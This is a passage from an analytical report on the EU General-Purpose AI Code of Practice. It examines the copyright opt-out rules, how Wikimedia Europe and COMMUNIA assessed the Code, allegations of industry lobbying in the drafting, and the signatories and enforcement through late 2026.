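The first website blocks the crawler in robots.txt, so the crawler must leave the blocked pages alone. If the provider later finds the same pages in another company's dataset, the robots.txt commitment does not apply, but the provider must still comply with copyright law.

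The second website has no robots.txt rule against the crawler and opts out only in ordinary prose in its terms of use. Unless the website also uses another recognised protocol, the Code does not commit the provider to skip it. However, the Code preserves the right to opt out "in any appropriate manner", and the provider is responsible for checking whether the terms count as a valid opt-out under national law. If they do, the provider could infringe copyright by copying the site, even while complying with the Code. In its 2026 reply to the European Parliament, the Commission left the meaning and scope of opt-outs to the Court of Justice.

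The third website is a freely licensed Wikimedia page with no opt-out. The crawler may copy it if the exception covers training, and the Code does not require the provider to credit the authors. But the licence requires credit if the model later reproduces a long passage from the page. An output without it might infringe copyright and fall under the Code's measure on technical safeguards.

### The Commission's work on opt-out protocols in 2026

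The Commission has been trying to settle which signals signatories must obey besides robots.txt. Its consultation closed on 23 January 2026, after a two-week extension, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. The Commission planned to hold workshops with stakeholders, publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*.

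CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We ?* reported strong disagreement in the consultation, which evaluated seven protocols. In *Copyright & AI*, an article on a technology-industry blog, de Champris (2026) reported that the first workshop, in June, also ended in disagreement and that the Commission delayed the second.

De Champris considered none of the seven protocols fit for purpose and objected most to two that had received particular attention from the Commission. These were TDMRep, which French publishers developed through a community group rather than a formal standards body, and CAWG, which comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group. De Champris argued that opt-outs stored in a file's metadata are unreliable because people can alter them and websites routinely strip them out. This is a serious practical problem, but robots.txt is also limited because it stays with the website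 and does not follow a photograph or article to other sites. De Champris also complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, although it had invited the Code's signatories by default.

In October, Creative Commons said there was still no agreed standard and complained that developers did not respect even existing tools such as robots.txt. It supported a European registry of opt-outs. The European Commission was finishing a study of such a registry, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The registry would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work from its content, so an opt-out could apply wherever a copy appeared.

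Wikimedia Europe's forecast from October 2024 has held up fairly well so far. The Commission has concentrated on technical fixes and says it will explore new measures to make licensing easier. But it is also reviewing the Copyright Directive, and in September 2026 it opened a consultation on possible future measures, including on AI (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). A reform before the legislative period ends in 2029 therefore remains possible.

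## The final Code and the influence of industry

Wikimedia Europe covered the finished Code in two short paragraphs of its July 2025 monitoring report. Dimi and Michele mentioned all three chapters but discussed only the one on copyright, and they did not say whether the text was good or bad for Wikimedia.

### Wikimedia Europe's account of the final text

On the collection of training data, Dimi and Michele quoted the commitment to "identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols" for opt-outs. The quotation is accurate, but it leaves out the conditions a protocol must meet, such as adoption by a standards body or general agreement in EU-level talks, so readers would probably think the commitment is broader than it is. Dimi and Michele also left out robots.txt, the one signal the Code names.

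Dimi and Michele wrote that the Code "says nothing specific" about outputs and keeps to general language about proportionate safeguards. That is fair about methods, because the Code doesn't prescribe any technique. But the Code is fairly specific about the aim, which is to stop models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. This clause would not cover an output that infringed a work the model had never been trained on. Dimi and Michele put a shortened version of the clause in quotation marks, which refers to preventing "infringements" in general. They also omitted the Code's second commitment on outputs, which concerns providers' terms of use.

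They made a more basic mistake in calling the Code a delegated act, which conflicts with their own report that a company could decline to sign. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes it as a "co-regulatory instrument" under Article 56. The Commission could give the Code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. An implementing act is a different kind of measure from a delegated act, and the Commission had not adopted an implementing act for the Code when the Ombudsman raised the question in early 2026.

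Dimi and Michele also reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Aleph Alpha had already signed, Meta had declined and Microsoft was "still pondering". Microsoft was among the about 26 signatories that the Commission announced on 1 August, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

### COMMUNIA's assessment

Dimi and Michele recommended COMMUNIA's "excellent assessment" for a closer reading. It is a better guide than their own summary because it quotes the clauses on opt-outs and outputs at length, including their conditions. However, it covers only the copyright chapter, so Wikimedia readers could not learn much from it about model documentation or safety.

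COMMUNIA was most satisfied with the rules on opt-outs. It wrote that the experts had "finally answered our calls" for a stronger commitment to signals other than robots.txt. It also noted that the Code no longer included the checks on third-party datasets, but did not say whether it approved of the change.

COMMUNIA had been most worried about the drafts' provisions on model outputs. It reported, without approval or criticism, that the final text had replaced the third draft's measure on memorisation with technical safeguards, but it considered the lighter duties for open-source developers an improvement.

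COMMUNIA remained disappointed about transparency. It thought public information about opt-outs would have supported the system better than a summary of training data alone.

In its 2025 annual report, COMMUNIA claimed that the final Code reflected its advocacy for users' rights. The Code does contain changes that COMMUNIA had requested, but other groups wanted some of them too. Rights holders pressed for stronger opt-out rules, and model providers criticized the first draft's measures on outputs. COMMUNIA may well have contributed to the changes, but how much is unclear from the drafts.

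### What Wikimedia Europe said about industry

Wikimedia Europe itself said little about industry. In March 2025, Dimi and Michele wrote that it was "unclear whether this will ever be taken up by large parts of the industry". They doubted whether companies would sign the Code, but did not say that companies were shaping its text.

In April, Dimi wrote that the draft rules had come under "significant pressure" from the US government and many technology companies. He linked to a Bloomberg report about the US government's pressure but gave no source for the companies. He did not say the pressure was improper or had changed the drafts. The July report, written when the outcome was known, did not return to the subject.

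These three reports contain no stronger criticism of industry influence. Others went much further, and their claims should not be read as Wikimedia Europe's.

### The lobbying investigation

Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, made the most detailed case at the end of April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on the two groups' interviews with participants and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states.

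The groups reported that the AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in the drafting. Model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, never received the promised minutes.

In the meetings open to everyone, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for their favourites. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or use a chat, so they mostly reacted with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, recalled the organisers saying that only minor changes were still possible.

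Corporate Europe Observatory then connected this access to changes in the text. In its best example, Google and Microsoft had both argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the systemic risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones. The third draft included that change. This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but it doesn't prove that the chairs made the change because of them.

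The copyright examples are weaker evidence of industry influence. Google and Microsoft had objected to checks on third-party datasets, and the third draft reduced the checks to reasonable efforts to obtain information. But according to COMMUNIA, every category of stakeholder had criticised the checks. The third draft also still required most providers to ban infringing uses in their terms, although the investigation presented its measure on infringing outputs as a softer replacement for such a ban. COMMUNIA had itself argued for a narrower measure on outputs.

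The investigation also appeared more than two months before the final text, so it could not cover later changes that went against the companies, such as firmer commitments on opt-outs and piracy sites.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the main charge, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to accept, because the AI Office ran provider workshops that other participants could not attend. Whether this amounted to favouring is more debatable. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that it could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

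### Peukert's meetings

The evidence about access to one of the drafters, Alexander Peukert, is firmer. Goethe University Frankfurt's list has 34 entries for his contacts on the copyright rules between November 2024 and June 2025.

| Type of contact | Entries | Named participants or hosts |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney |
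| Talks and lectures | 6 | Legal conferences and a law school |
| Rights holders | 5 | The press agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, music publishers, scientific publishers |
| Governments | 4 | Germany (twice), Finland, Italy |
| Academics | 4 | Members of the European Copyright Society (twice), other researchers |
| Industry associations | 2 | AI Chamber, Bitkom |
| Open Future | 1 | Open Future Foundation |
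| Lisbon Council | 1 | Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank |
| No organisation named | 2 | None |

Developers had more meetings with Peukert than rights holders did, and far more than groups that speak for users. Six of the nine meetings with developers took place between 16 January and 20 February 2025, when he was collecting reactions to the second draft. He met two rights holders in the same weeks and Open Future a few days later. After the third draft came out, he met developers and rights holders three times each.

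This fits the argument that companies had the chairs' attention when the copyright measures were getting weaker. But the list gives only the date, place, participants and a short description. It does not show who asked for a meeting, what anyone said or whether Peukert turned other groups away. It also excludes the official workshops and covers only one of the 13 experts who wrote the Code.

The two meetings listed without a name, on 16 January and 16 April, could have been with developers. Wikimedia Europe is not on the list, but it may never have asked for a meeting, so its absence does not show that it was shut out.

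### The complaint about the Commission's consultants

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the drafting. The Commission had hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies the Code would cover. Wavestone helped French firms adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the Code. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS had large technology companies among its corporate members, which paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

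According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments that fed into the drafting. The last task matters most because a summary can make an objection look stronger or weaker, but the investigation produced no example of a slanted summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, but he thought they could be a political problem.

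In June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a vested commercial interest (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They also said that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision, so these claims remain allegations.

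The Ombudsman did open an inquiry into a different complaint on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). That complaint, which did not concern the consultants, came from a member of the European Parliament, who argued that the Code exempts some providers from recording energy use that the AI Act requires them to document. The Commission had replied that it could only judge whether the Code as a whole was adequate.

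### MEPs' objections

MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act first complained in March 2025, while the Code was still being drafted. A group that included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen of their "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the law, ANSA reported in *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

Benifei, Axel Voss and three other MEPs wrote again after publication. They alleged that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute and rules on assessing and reducing risk to be weakened. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quoted them asking why nobody had consulted Parliament when most providers "reportedly received the full text of the final draft".

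The MEPs wrote "reportedly" and did not claim to know this first-hand. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had also claimed that a few US companies had exclusive access to the latest text, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, which appeared on 30 June, before the Code was published. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which studies AI governance, so they may have had good sources, but they did not name any.

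Peukert's list neither supports nor disproves the claim. Its only entries about the final version are meetings with the German, Italian and Finnish governments in late June. The last developer named is Alibaba, in May, for a presentation of the third draft. The Commission or another chair could still have sent the text to companies.

The complaint about late removals is also only partly true of the copyright chapter. In March, the third draft had already made the public summary of a provider's copyright policy optional. The checks on third-party datasets were dropped only in the final version, but Peukert had told participants that this might happen.

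Benifei did not regard the Code as a complete defeat. He told Andrews that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won "important concessions" and so had no excuse for failing to uphold the text.

### The case for involving providers

There were practical reasons to give providers special access. They have to carry out the Code's measures and know which ones are technically possible. The Code is also voluntary, so it would have achieved little if no large provider signed it. One civil-society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

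But the Code's dependence on signatures also gave companies bargaining power. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was underestimating its position. It could make the Code generally valid without the companies' agreement, and those that refused to sign would still have to comply with the AI Act. This is a good argument against making concessions merely to win signatures, though the Commission would still need providers' technical advice.

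Industry groups criticised the final Code. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, said that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). In a press release cited by Andrews, CCIA's Boniface de Champris said that the safety measures had become simpler but the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. The opt-out commitment had indeed become stricter.

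CCIA's dissatisfaction shows that industry did not get everything it asked for, but it is little evidence of how much influence industry had. Trade associations often call new rules unworkable. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that Google once said it could not handle right-to-be-forgotten requests, but now processes them in large numbers.

Google signed the Code with reservations, while Meta refused to sign. Of the eight developers named in Peukert's list, only Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the signatories in September 2026, so meeting with a chair evidently did not guarantee that a company would sign.

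### Signatories and enforcement up to late 2026

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta was still not on the list, and neither were Alibaba and other large Chinese developers.

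The list was shorter than the roughly 26 names announced in August 2025. One company, Accexible, was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but no longer on it by September. But most of the best-known American developers had signed, and Wikimedia Europe's doubt that the industry would be willing to adopt the Code now looks too pessimistic.

Signatories also have a continuing forum with the regulator. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined an AI Office-led group, which first met on 30 January 2026 and coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. The group gives providers another chance to influence how the Code works in practice after drafting has ended.

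The AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expected providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. His firm represents providers, so he had seen the requests from their side. His account suggests that the Code has become a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign.

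Copyright was a large part of this first round. The Commission asked more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

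Critics wanted faster and better-funded enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to enforce both the Act and the Code in full, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised their concern that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The Commission had meanwhile sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about recent safety incidents.
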